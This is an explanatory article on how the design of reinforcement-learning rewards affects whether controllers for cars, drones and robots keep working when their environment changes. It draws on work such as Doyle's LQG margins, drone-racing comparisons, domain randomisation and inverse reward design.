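# How reward design affects the robustness of reinforcement learning controllers when the environment changes

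## Rewards, controllers and environment change: the basics

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A computer program acts, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total. The rule that produces those numbers is called the reward. People write this rule and usually run the training in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Researchers have used the method to make simulated cars drive, legged robots walk and robot arms open drawers.

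After training, the controller runs in a different environment. The road may be wetter than in the simulator, the motors weaker, or the camera images delayed, or other drivers may behave differently. Some controllers still perform the task under such changes and others fail, partly because of the rewards they were trained with.

### A car, a road and a number

For a car crossing a roundabout, the state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's position, speed and heading and the movements of the cars around it. An action is a setting of the steering wheel and pedals. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. It covers both the physics of the tyres and engine and the behaviour of the other drivers. The reward function assigns a number to each step. Together, these elements form a Markov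 decision process. The policy, or controller, is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. The car often observes less than the full state, for example when a lorry blocks its camera's view.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return G of one attempt at the task (an episode) is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on until the episode ends. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Traffic and random events vary from one episode to the next, so a policy's score is the average of G over many episodes.

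Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car in dense traffic with a simple reward. At each step, the car received a reward equal to the distance it covered along the route in that step, plus 0.1 times its speed as a fraction of 50 km/h. At the end of the episode, it received 10 for arriving, −10 for leaving the road or −20 for a collision. Suppose that the route is 100 metres long, distance is measured in metres, and the car drives at a steady 36 km/h in a simulator with ten steps per second, so that it covers one metre per step. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the total reward is 100 + 7.2 + 10 = 117.2 for a successful run and 50 + 3.6 − 20 = 33.6 for a run that ends in a crash halfway.

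A car that never leaves its parking place earns 0. With these numbers, the reward ranks a crash above staying parked, which its designers probably did not intend. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) made the same comparison for nine published driving rewards, and seven ranked the crash higher.

### What goes into a reward

The arrival bonus and the reward for progress form the task reward, which defines what the car should achieve. The −10 and −20 are penalties, negative rewards for unwanted events. Speed is hardly the purpose of a journey, so the reward for it looks like a shaping term, an added reward meant to guide learning without changing what counts as success. The reward for progress could also be called shaping, since only arrival really matters to a passenger. The distinction is blurry in practice, and designers rarely make it. Knox and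 colleagues found shaping in 13 of 19 publications on driving, including rewards for keeping to the lane centre and for steering straight. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none described its shaping separately from its true reward.

Designers usually multiply each term by a reward weight and add up the results. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of driving rewards into four groups, which gives

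R = w₁ · safety + w₂ · progress + w₃ · comfort + w₄ · traffic rules

They point out that the best weights may differ from one manoeuvre or setting to another. But the designer picks the weights for the simulator, and the car keeps the resulting behaviour wherever it drives.

The rule for ending an episode also affects how much reward the controller collects. In the example, the penalty for a crash is 20 points, but a crash at the halfway mark also ends the run, so the car misses the 63.6 points it would have earned in the second half and loses 83.6 in total. If it crashes on the last metre, it loses only about 31. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses an ending rule of this kind, in which a car leaves the simulation when it reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead stops the offending car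 immediately and leaves it in the scene as an obstacle for the others. Two projects can therefore report the same collision penalty but punish collisions quite differently. Knox and colleagues want authors to report the ending rule, the discount factor and the length of a time step along with the reward. Only one of the ten papers they studied in detail did so thoroughly.

Two learning algorithms recur in the experiments. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gathers new experience with the current policy and uses it to improve that policy in steps that are kept small. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from stored older experience as well as new experience, and it adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choice of actions random.

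### What can change

The nominal environment is the one in which the policy was trained, usually a simulator with fixed settings. An environment shift is any difference between that environment and the one where the policy is used. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for controllers in changing environments, classifies shifts by where they enter the loop between controller and environment. Four kinds of shift cover most cases relevant to reward design.

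One kind of environment change is a change in physics. Li and colleagues, for example, varied their car's mass and maximum steering angle from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values. In one test run with both at 0.75 times, a car with a standard learned policy ran off the road. The same commands produced smaller steering angles and stronger acceleration than in training.

Another kind of environment change affects sensing and delay, and includes noisy sensors, missing readings and commands that arrive late. In Chen and colleagues' tests, delay reduced a simulated hopping robot's score by about two thirds, because a balancing machine falls over when it reacts late.

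Layout changes alter how the environment is arranged, and include a different town, a narrower lane or a goal in a new position. When Chen and colleagues moved the target in a robot arm's pushing task by 25 centimetres, the arm's score fell by about a quarter.

The environment also changes when other agents behave differently. Driving policies often train by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the cars. Distelzweig and colleagues tested such a policy on 1,000 crowded traffic scenes. It scored 59.5 out of 100 when a policy of its own kind drove the other cars, and 37.1 when they replayed recorded human journeys and did not react to it.

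Real deployments involve several of these changes at once. Chen and colleagues tested two of their strongest methods under combined changes, and both fell below half their nominal scores.

### Keeping the policy or keeping the reward

Suppose the car's steering weakens. An engineer can keep using the old policy without training it further in the new environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this zero-shot policy transfer and evaluates the policy by its score in the new environment. Alternatively, the engineer can use the same reward to train a new policy on the changed car.

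Strictly speaking, robustness is how well a fixed policy keeps doing the intended task under a stated shift, without retraining. People often confuse this with how well a controller can be retrained after the shift, but the reward plays a different role in each case. Once training ends, the reward has no further influence on a fixed policy, so it can help only by favouring habits during training that happen to survive the change, such as braking early in a driving task. A controller that is retrained doesn't need these habits, because it will learn the new braking point, but its reward must still rank good driving above bad driving under the new conditions.

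According to an old argument, rewards transfer to new environments better than policies do. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which covers methods that infer a reward from demonstrations, repeats this argument, stating that a slight change in the environment may make a policy useless while the reward still applies. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) gives some theoretical support for the claim about policies. It shows that a guarantee of near-optimal behaviour may no longer hold after the transition rule changes, although it still holds if the old and new rules are very similar in the states that matter.

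*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an exact condition for a reward to remain correct when the environment changes: the reward must produce the same best policy as the true reward under every transition rule in the set of interest. A reward can do this in the training environment and fail in all others. For example, a reward term might score each turn of the steering wheel by where that turn usually takes the training car. The term then depends on that car's steering response, so it rewards the wrong action on a car that turns less sharply.

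*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of data sources, an inferred reward is essentially unconstrained in a new environment if the transition rules differ in enough states. However, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on results showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of transition rules can remove this ambiguity.

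### How to measure robustness

The simplest measure is the success rate under a perturbation, the share of episodes in which the policy completes the task after a specified change. Li and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each of 25 combinations of mass and steering. With 100 episodes, a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between neighbouring combinations could be due to chance.

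Many papers instead report the drop from nominal performance, which can be very misleading. In Li and colleagues' unshifted roundabout, PPO reached the destination in 1% of episodes. Its success rate could fall by at most one percentage point under any shift, so it would look very robust by this measure. The size of a drop also depends on both the weakness of the policy and the difficulty of the new environment. The self-play policy that fell from 59.5 to 37.1 lost 38% of its score. Under the same change of traffic, a simple rule-based driver with no training fell from 20.6 to 12.2, a loss of 41%. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents, which may well be right, but this drop alone is not enough to establish it.

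The worst case over a set is the lowest score that a policy gets in any environment from a stated collection:

worst case = minimum over p in P of J(π, p)

where J(π, p) is the expected return of policy π under transition rule p, and P is the collection. Villin and colleagues use a counterpart for reused rewards: they retrain with the inferred reward in each environment and take the largest shortfall from the best possible policy. A worst case means nothing without its set, since a wide enough set defeats any controller. The lowest of many noisy measurements also tends to come out lower than the truth.

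Evaluators should measure performance on the task rather than the training reward, because the reward itself may be flawed. One measure may not be enough. Chen and colleagues compared two methods for opening a drawer with a robot arm under shifted conditions. Both succeeded in about 99.6% of episodes, but one stayed within its limit for joint strain 84% of the time, while the other never did.

### Three routes from reward to robustness

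The reward is one of several influences on a controller's robustness. Chen and colleagues gave 20 learning algorithms the same task specifications, and the algorithms designed for robustness beat the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest shifts and by 5.1 points under the most severe. This gap came from the choice of algorithm alone. When the reward does affect robustness, it does so in one of three ways.

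The policy that maximises a reward may leave little or no safety margin, which is the distance a policy keeps from states or settings in which it fails. If the reward increases with speed and the simulator is exact, the best policy may brake so late that the car stops half a metre from an obstacle. At 36 km/h, an extra tenth of a second of delay makes the car travel one metre further before it brakes, so it hits the obstacle.

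The reward may also express the designer's intention only in the training environment. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) explains that a new environment can offer options that were absent in training, so two rewards that led to identical behaviour before may lead to different behaviour there. The driving policy in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) escaped the red-light penalty by crossing through the oncoming lane. On roads with a barrier down the middle, the same penalty would have looked sound. Hand-tuning doesn't protect against this, because it checks a reward only in the environment where the car trained. Knox and colleagues heard from researchers behind eight papers about how they had designed their rewards, and in all eight cases they had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably.

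Finally, the reward may change which policy learning finds, even when the best policy stays the same. If the collision penalty in the worked example rises from 20 to 200, a skilled driver who crashes halfway in one run out of 100 still averages about 115 points, far more than a parked car. But a beginner who crashes in nine runs out of ten averages about −120, so learning may settle on never moving. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest starting from a better policy, or using a penalty that grows as driving improves. Potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged, can also change which policy a limited amount of training finds.

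Designers order their steps so that each follows the ones it depends on. They set the task reward first, because penalties for crashes and rule violations have to be weighed against it. Next they add shaping terms to make the task learnable, then penalties on effort and abrupt actions, and then the entropy bonus. After that they introduce any variation during training, either in the traffic or in the reward itself. Reward conditioning, for example, draws the reward weights at random and gives them to the policy as an input. Designers test the controller under shift last, and often return to the task reward as a result.

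## Why the best policy in training can fail after a change

A safety margin usually makes a policy less efficient. A car that keeps a longer gap arrives later, and a robot that stays away from a drop walks further. The policy loses this efficiency in every episode but benefits from the margin only in episodes where something goes wrong. If little goes wrong in the simulator, a policy with a smaller margin scores higher.

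### A shortcut along an edge

Suppose a robot has to walk to a charging station and loses 1 point per step. The short route takes 10 steps, 8 of them along the edge of a platform. The safe route takes 14 steps and stays clear of the edge. At each step along the edge, the robot falls off with probability p and loses 100 points. If it falls, it lands on a lower floor and walks the rest of the way on that floor, so it can fall only once.

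The robot gets past all 8 edge steps with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the expected cost of the short route is

C(p) = 10 + 100 × [1 − (1 − p)⁸]

The safe route costs 14 whatever the value of p.

| Slip chance per edge step | Chance of a fall | Cost of short route | Cost of safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 10.8 | 14 |
| 0.005 | 3.9% | 13.9 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 17.7 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 43.7 | 14 |

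The two routes have the same average score when (1 − p)⁸ = 0.96, which gives a slip chance p of about 0.0051. If the simulator has a slip chance of 0.001, the best policy takes the short route and scores 3.2 points more per trip, on average, than the safe route. On a real floor with a slip chance of 0.05, the same policy averages 29.7 points less per trip than the safe route, and the robot falls on about one trip in three.

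Tests in the simulator would give little warning. At a slip chance of 0.001, the robot falls about once in 125 trips, so there is a 45% chance that 100 test trips include no fall.

The reward still works on the slippery floor, since retraining there would produce a policy that takes the safe route. But the fixed policy can't switch to that route unless it has also learned it.

Most tasks offer a range of distances instead of two routes. A policy that maximises the reward increases its distance from the edge until another centimetre would lose more reward than it saves by preventing accidents. The saving depends on how often accidents happen in training. In a simulator with no slips, noise or delays, another centimetre prevents no accidents, so the best policy stays right at the edge.

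### Doyle's controllers without guaranteed margins

Control engineers met this problem long before reinforcement learning became common. For a machine that obeys linear equations, with Gaussian noise in its motion and its sensors, they knew how to design the best possible controller, meaning the one that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. This linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the machine's state from the noisy measurements, and a feedback rule multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers to produce a command.

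If the controller can measure the full state directly, it needs no filter, and the optimal feedback rule has a guaranteed margin. The machine remains stable even if every command has only a little more than half its intended effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed once the filter is added.

Doyle proved this with a machine that has just two state variables. Suppose that each command really has m times the effect that the filter's model assumes, so that m = 1 when the model is exact. The machine can be stable only if

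1 + (1 − m) × d × f > 0

Here f is the strength of the feedback, which rises with the weight on errors in the cost function. The other factor, d, is the strength of the filter's corrections, which rises with the size of the disturbances. If both equal 30, their product is 900, and the condition fails when m exceeds 1 by more than 1/900. A motor 0.12% stronger than modeled would therefore make the machine unstable. As d and f grow, the margin approaches zero.

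The weakness comes from combining the feedback with the filter, which uses the assumed model to predict what each command will do. If the real effect differs, the filter's estimate of the system's state becomes wrong, and the controller acts on that estimate. Many LQG controllers have good stability margins, but Doyle concluded that designers must check the margins of each design because optimality doesn't guarantee them.

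Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that reinforcement learning has the same problem. They used the negative of the LQG cost as the reward and gave the policy only noisy measurements. In their version of Doyle's example, the optimal controller keeps the machine stable only while commands have between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times their nominal effect. They then searched for a policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The best one they found had an LQG cost about 8% above the optimum and kept the machine stable between 0.9633 and 1.0109, so a motor just over 1% too strong would still make the machine unstable.

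The fragility comes from the combination of the reward and the training environment. Noisy estimates or a shortage of data can't explain it, because the expected reward was calculated exactly instead of being estimated from simulated runs.

Their other example, a simplified flexible aircraft, suggests that the reward may barely distinguish robust policies from fragile ones. In 25 searches with the same reward, the resulting policies scored between 4% and 18% worse than the optimum. Their robustness margins, on a measure that combines changes in the strength and timing of commands, ranged from 1.3% to 31%.

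Adding more random disturbances during training makes the margin smaller in Doyle's example, because d in the formula above rises with the disturbances. Random pushes from outside also don't change how the machine responds to commands, so they don't prepare the policy for a stronger motor. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the commands by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and b for each round of data collection. As they raised b from 0 to 0.4, the margins grew in both examples, and so did the nominal cost.

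The reward weights also affect the margin. In Doyle's example, the margin shrinks as the weight on errors increases relative to the weight on control effort. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that the effect of changing the weights can be hard to predict in more complex problems, and they prefer to perturb the commands instead.

### How much a margin costs

A designer who wants a margin needs to know how much performance it will cost. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, worked this out for linear machines whose full state the controller can measure. They designed controllers against an imaginary opponent that adds the most harmful disturbance it can afford. A number γ sets the price of disturbances, so a low γ means a strong opponent and produces a more cautious controller. They then measured the extra cost of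 that controller when no opponent is present. Leaving out factors that depend on other properties of the machine, they proved that

σ²η²/γ⁴ ≤ extra nominal cost ≤ σ²/(νγ⁴)

Here σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise. The number ν measures how well commands can move the machine in the direction they influence least, and η measures how strongly disturbances can move it under the ordinary optimal controller. A machine that responds well to commands in every direction therefore gives up little performance for robustness, while one that disturbances move easily gives up a lot. Doubling γ cuts both bounds by a factor of 16. The bounds hold only when γ is large enough, so they apply only to fairly mild opponents.

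The same analysis suggests that a controller can gain a little margin with only a small increase in nominal cost. The increase grows roughly with the square of the distance between the chosen feedback numbers and the optimal ones, so a 2% departure from the optimum adds about four times as much as a 1% departure, though both add little. The robot on the platform has no such intermediate option, because it must either walk four more steps or accept the whole risk.

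In a simulation of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed control, the ordinary optimal controller did best under plain random noise, with the robust one close behind. The robust controller did best when the average disturbance drifted slowly and when the disturbance was the worst possible. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the bounds to estimating the state from measurements. In its simulations, robustness reduced ordinary performance even more when a machine had both weak controls and uninformative sensors.

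### Three ways to race a drone

Racing drones fly close to their physical limits, so they are a hard test of safety margins outside linear theory. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three controllers that had to fly a quadrotor through a series of gates as fast as possible.

Trajectory tracking first spends hours computing the fastest possible flight, including where the drone should be at each moment. A second program then makes the drone follow this timetable using model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the drone and carries out the first command of each plan. The fastest flight uses all the available thrust, leaving little for corrections.

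Contouring control also follows a reference path, but it doesn't set a time for reaching each point. It balances progress along the path against distance from it, so a drone that is delayed can continue from where it is.

The third controller is a policy trained with PPO, with no reference path. Its reward at each step is

r = (previous distance to the next gate's centre) − (current distance) − 0.01 × (rate of rotation)

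with −10 for a collision and +10 for finishing.

All three relied on the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them in simulation from 50 random starting positions, with a delay of 40 milliseconds. They first used the simple model, varying thrust and drag at random, then a more realistic aerodynamic model, and finally a real drone.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
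|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44% (4.92 s) | 76% (5.03 s) | 100% (5.14 s) |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20% (5.34 s) | 100% (5.26 s) |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% (5.54 s) | 85% (5.35 s) |

The percentages are success rates, and the times are average lap times. The learned policy had the slowest laps on the simple model, about 4% slower than trajectory tracking, but by far the highest success rate in the two harder tests.

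These results don't isolate the effect of the reward. The learned policy differed in its optimisation method as well as its objective, and for real flights Song and colleagues also randomly varied drag and thrust and simulated a delay. The two older methods can also fly more safely than they did here. In earlier work, a tracking controller with a lower thrust limit finished every real run, at 6.12 seconds a lap, and a contouring controller that an expert tuned at the track averaged 5.8 seconds. The 0% result therefore applies to tracking a plan with no thrust in reserve, not to trajectory tracking in general.

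Two further experiments separate the causes. In one, Song and colleagues trained a policy to track the time-optimal trajectory, using the same objective function as the model predictive controller. Both the policy and the controller reached the optimal lap time of 4.9 seconds on the simple model, and both failed on the realistic one. The policy tracked the trajectory less accurately than the controller did. Reinforcement learning alone therefore didn't provide the robustness.

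The other experiment used the same learning algorithm with two rewards, one for tracking the trajectory and one for progress towards the gates. Neither policy was trained with random variation in the physics. Both did well on the simple model. On the realistic model, the tracking policy failed, while the progress policy passed every gate and kept its lap times low. It also flew closer to the centres of the gates. This is good evidence that a change of reward can make a policy more robust, though it comes from only one racing task.

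It's less clear which feature of the reward helped. Unlike the tracking cost, the progress reward has no timetable, but it also adds a collision penalty and a finishing bonus. The timetable is probably the main problem with the tracking cost. It depends on the thrust and drag of the simple model, just as a reward for particular steering movements depends on the steering of the training car. When the real drone falls behind, the tracking cost favours chasing a position the drone can no longer reach, even if that means cutting a corner into a gate.

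The progress reward may also help because it rewards speed only approximately. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained racing drones with a very similar reward. They calculated that the fastest possible lap of their track would take 1.07 seconds, or 1.53 seconds if the drone had to pass through the centre of each gate. Their fastest learned policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation. They regard this gap as a flaw in the reward and suggest adding terms that would encourage the drone to fly closer to the gate edges. But the distance the drone keeps from those edges is also a safety margin, and a reward that matched lap time perfectly would remove much of it.

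Song and colleagues later flew a more powerful drone, which completed all 15 laps. On one flight, an old battery lost a lot of voltage and the drone slowed down, but the policy kept it under control. A tracking controller would have had to stick to its planned timing with less thrust.

Other methods can also provide the missing margin. *MPCC++* (2024) added explicit safety constraints to contouring control to keep the drone from hitting the gates, and a correction for effects that the model left out. The resulting controller matched the lap times of the best learned policy and succeeded in every real flight. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) warns that comparisons between learned and classical drone controllers often give them different objectives, data, and information about the route ahead, which can exaggerate the advantage of learning.

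Whether a policy fails also depends on the size of the change. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) compared a learned policy with model predictive control on a drone that changes shape in mid-air. The learned policy handled small disturbances more reliably, but the model predictive controller recovered from large disturbances that made the learned policy fail.

### Light traffic and heavy traffic

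In driving, the margin can depend on how crowded the training roads were. *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (Zhang, Macke and colleagues, 2022) studies automated cars that try to prevent stop-and-go waves where a side road joins a highway. The automated cars share one policy, and simulated human drivers control the other vehicles. At each step, an automated car receives a reward that rises with the average speed of all vehicles, minus a constant time penalty. It also receives a bonus when it leaves the road.

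The first policy was trained with 1,650 vehicles an hour arriving on the highway, 30% of them automated and evenly spaced. Average speed and the number of vehicles getting through both fell considerably as the inflow was raised towards 2,000. Heavier traffic slows vehicles under any policy, so this drop is weak evidence that the policy lacks robustness. A fairer test is to run it at the same inflow as policies trained in other traffic conditions and compare the results.

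Zhang and colleagues trained and compared 30 policies, one for each combination of three inflows, two ways of placing the automated cars and five shares of automated cars. The reward had the same form for all of them. The best policy was trained at the heaviest inflow, 2,000 vehicles an hour, with 30% automated cars in random positions. It improved on all-human traffic even when only 1% of the vehicles were automated. Random placement in training gave better results even in tests with evenly spaced automated cars.

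Heavy traffic may be a better training ground because it contains both dense and sparse stretches, while light traffic is mostly sparse. Training in heavy traffic therefore covers many of the situations that occur in light traffic. Similarly, if the robot on the platform trains on the slippery floor, it takes the safe route everywhere and loses only 3.2 extra points on the dry floor.

The winning policy's lead on the original road may be partly luck, since it was the best of 30 on those tests and each combination had only one training run. Its results on new roads are more convincing because they played no part in the selection. It did better than all-human traffic on a highway with two side roads, even when these were only 200 metres apart. It also helped on a two-lane highway, where it controlled 10% of the cars in the right lane. Zhang and colleagues tested only the winner on these roads,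 so other policies might have worked there too.

*Evaluating the robustness of DQN and QR-DQN under domain randomization*, a bachelor's thesis (Zwetsloot, 2025), provides similar evidence from two other learning algorithms, trained in a highway simulator with its standard reward. Varying the traffic uniformly sometimes had little effect or even a negative one, while concentrating training on difficult traffic could improve robustness.

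### When the best policy is also robust

One could object that optimisation isn't to blame for any of these failures. The robot on the platform found the best route for a slip chance of 0.001, but the designer then sent it to a floor where the chance was 0.05. If the designer had trained it on the right mixture of floors, the best policy would have been robust.

For example, suppose that 10% of the training floors have a slip chance of 0.05 and the rest have 0.001, and that the robot can't tell them apart. The short route now loses an average of 0.9 × 10.8 + 0.1 × 43.7, or about 14.1, in reward. This makes the safe route slightly better, even though the reward and the penalty for a fall haven't changed.

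This method, training on many randomly varied versions of the environment, is called domain randomisation. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives the objective for linear machines:

J_DR(K) = average of J(K; A, B) over the chosen distribution of (A, B)

Here A and B describe how the machine moves and how it responds to commands, K is the controller, and J is its cost. The search covers only controllers that keep every machine in the distribution stable, and the paper has to assume that at least one exists. That assumption can hold when the machines are similar enough, but if they differ too much, no single fixed controller will stabilize all of them, whatever the reward.

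Robustness gained through domain randomisation need not reduce performance in the long run. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) considered a designer who estimates a model of an unknown linear machine from data. They proved that, with a suitable distribution, domain randomisation's performance gap from the optimal controller shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate, the same rate as when the designer treats the estimated model as exact. With little data, they found that worst-case design does better, because it can stabilise a machine that the designer knows only roughly.

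Ferede and colleagues tested the idea on real drones. They trained policies with the same reward and algorithm but randomly varied each physical parameter by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% in either direction. They flew each policy three times for 12 seconds. The results for their larger drone were as follows.

| Variation in training | Average reward in simulation | Average reward in real flight | Gates passed in real flight |
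|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 13 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 93 | 72 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 88 | 71 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 74 | 63 | 41–42 |

The policy with the highest score in simulation did by far the worst in reality, and the same happened with the smaller drone. Since the reward was the same throughout, the difference must come from the training environments. A designer who looked only at the simulation scores would have picked the wrong policy.

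Training with variation protects a policy only against changes similar to those in training. In simulation, the policies for the small drone crashed in at least 99.8% of runs on the large one, even when trained with 30% variation. The two drones differ by more than that. A general policy, trained on a range wide enough to include both, flew both real drones successfully but earned less reward on each than the policies specialised for that drone with 10% to 30% variation.

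In some tasks, a controller can still work after a change even if it was trained without variation. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) found that a small drone trained this way flew level and stable, though it held its height less accurately. Too much variation made performance considerably worse, and the paper recommends varying most physical parameters by 10% to 20%.

So the objection is right, but it requires the designer to know which environments the policy will run in and how often. If only 5% of the training floors are slippery, the short route has an average cost of about 12.4 and is best again, although the robot still falls on a third of its trips on those floors. If the designer judged the policy by its worst floor instead of the average, a single slippery floor in the set would make the safe route best. A higher penalty for falling would also favour the safe route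 when the designer doesn't know how common slippery floors are.

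## Writing a task reward that still means the right thing elsewhere

The robot on the platform had a sound reward, so retraining could have fixed its behaviour. In other cases, the reward no longer matches the intended task when the environment changes, and retraining only makes the robot better at the wrong task.

### A hazard nobody thought of

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a yard. Its designer gives it 20 points for arriving, and subtracts 1 point for each square of dirt it crosses and 3 for each square of grass. The training yards contain only dirt and grass, and the robot behaves well in all of them. Then it has to cross a yard that also has lava. The reward has no term for lava, so the robot loses no points for crossing it. The direct route, over 4 squares of dirt and 2 of lava, scores 20 − 4 = 16 points. A detour over 10 squares of dirt scores only 20 − 10 = 10, so the robot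 drives into the lava.

More testing in the training yards wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because those yards had no lava. The robot would have behaved the same there even with an extra penalty of 50 points per lava square.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a method around this ambiguity. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

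P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value, according to the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0, the designer might as well pick one at random. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) / Z

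Z adds up exp(β × V) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without it, a true reward that gave every behaviour a high score would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

For example, suppose the training yard has two routes, one over 8 squares of dirt and the other over 4 squares of dirt and 2 of grass. The written reward subtracts 1 point per square of dirt and 3 per square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route and loses 8 points instead of 10. The true penalty for grass may be 3 points, or it may be only 1, in which case the grass route would have been better by 2 points. Let β be 1, and suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one leading to each route. The designer then writes the reward that leads to the dirt route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, if the true penalty is 3, and with probability 12% if it is 1. If the robot initially considers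 the two penalties equally likely, it should be 88% confident after seeing the written reward that the true penalty is 3.

Neither route contains lava, so the designer would be equally likely to write this reward whether the true lava penalty was 0 or 50. The written reward therefore doesn't change the estimate for lava. The method produces a confident estimate for grass and an uncertain one for lava, which is what the designer's tests justify.

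Real problems have too many possible rewards to sum over when computing Z. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either approximate Z with a random sample of rewards or treat the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of good driving in the training yard, then apply standard methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The robot still has to choose a route, and averaging over the plausible rewards would discard its uncertainty about them. If lava might be worth −50 or 50 points, its average value is 0, and the robot crosses it just as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of plausible rewards and choose the route with the highest worst-case score across them. The direct route could score as little as 16 − 100 = −84, while the detour scores 10 whatever lava is worth, so the robot takes the detour.

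In worst-case planning, the robot's choice can depend on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale, even if the robot's beliefs stay the same. If scores are measured relative to the detour, the detour scores 0 under every plausible reward, and the robot takes another route only if that route is better under all of them. In preliminary tests, the best zero point was the robot's average behaviour in training, which makes familiar behaviour the default. It also helped to take the worst case separately at each step, because a small sample of rewards is likely to include one that penalises lava but less likely to include one that scores every kind of terrain low.

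The main experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava. In one version, the robot had a separate detector for each terrain. In another, the robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training, but one mistook lava for grass and the other mistook it for the target. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for lava that looked like the target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sets of sensors recognised.

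Two harder versions removed the lava detector. Each square produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer built the reward from examples of dirt, grass and target only. When the designer fitted the reward directly to the raw numbers, the cautious robot still avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on the label. The classifier had no label for lava, and on many maps it was likely to call at least one lava square a target. This is a good reason to be careful with classifier-based rewards, since the label does not show how unfamiliar the input was.

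The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even when it is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If the unknown squares in the yard were worth 50 points each, the direct route would score 116, and the robot would give up 106 points by taking the detour.

The method also relies on the true reward being among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of features, and they expect the method to fail if, for example, the robot sees terrain only as colour values, because no weighted sum of those would match the true reward. The robot in Lavaland plans its route after seeing the new map. A fixed policy trained with PPO doesn't replan, so its designer would have to build in the caution during training, on maps that already contain something unfamiliar.

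### Searching for the road that exposes the mistake

A robot that is unsure about lava could also ask its designer. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) observe that designers revise their rewards repeatedly, usually after something has gone wrong. Their program tries to prompt those revisions earlier. It keeps a set of plausible candidates for the true reward, picks a new environment, and shows the designer how the robot would behave there. The designer corrects the reward, the program updates its set, and the process repeats.

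The program picks the environment with the highest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer's answer

The program measures uncertainty as entropy, which is high when many different rewards remain plausible. A yard of only dirt and grass can't reduce uncertainty about the lava penalty, because every penalty leads to the same route. A yard with lava across the direct route can reduce it a lot, because different plausible rewards lead to different routes there. The current reward also tends to fail in such environments, even though the program doesn't search for failures.

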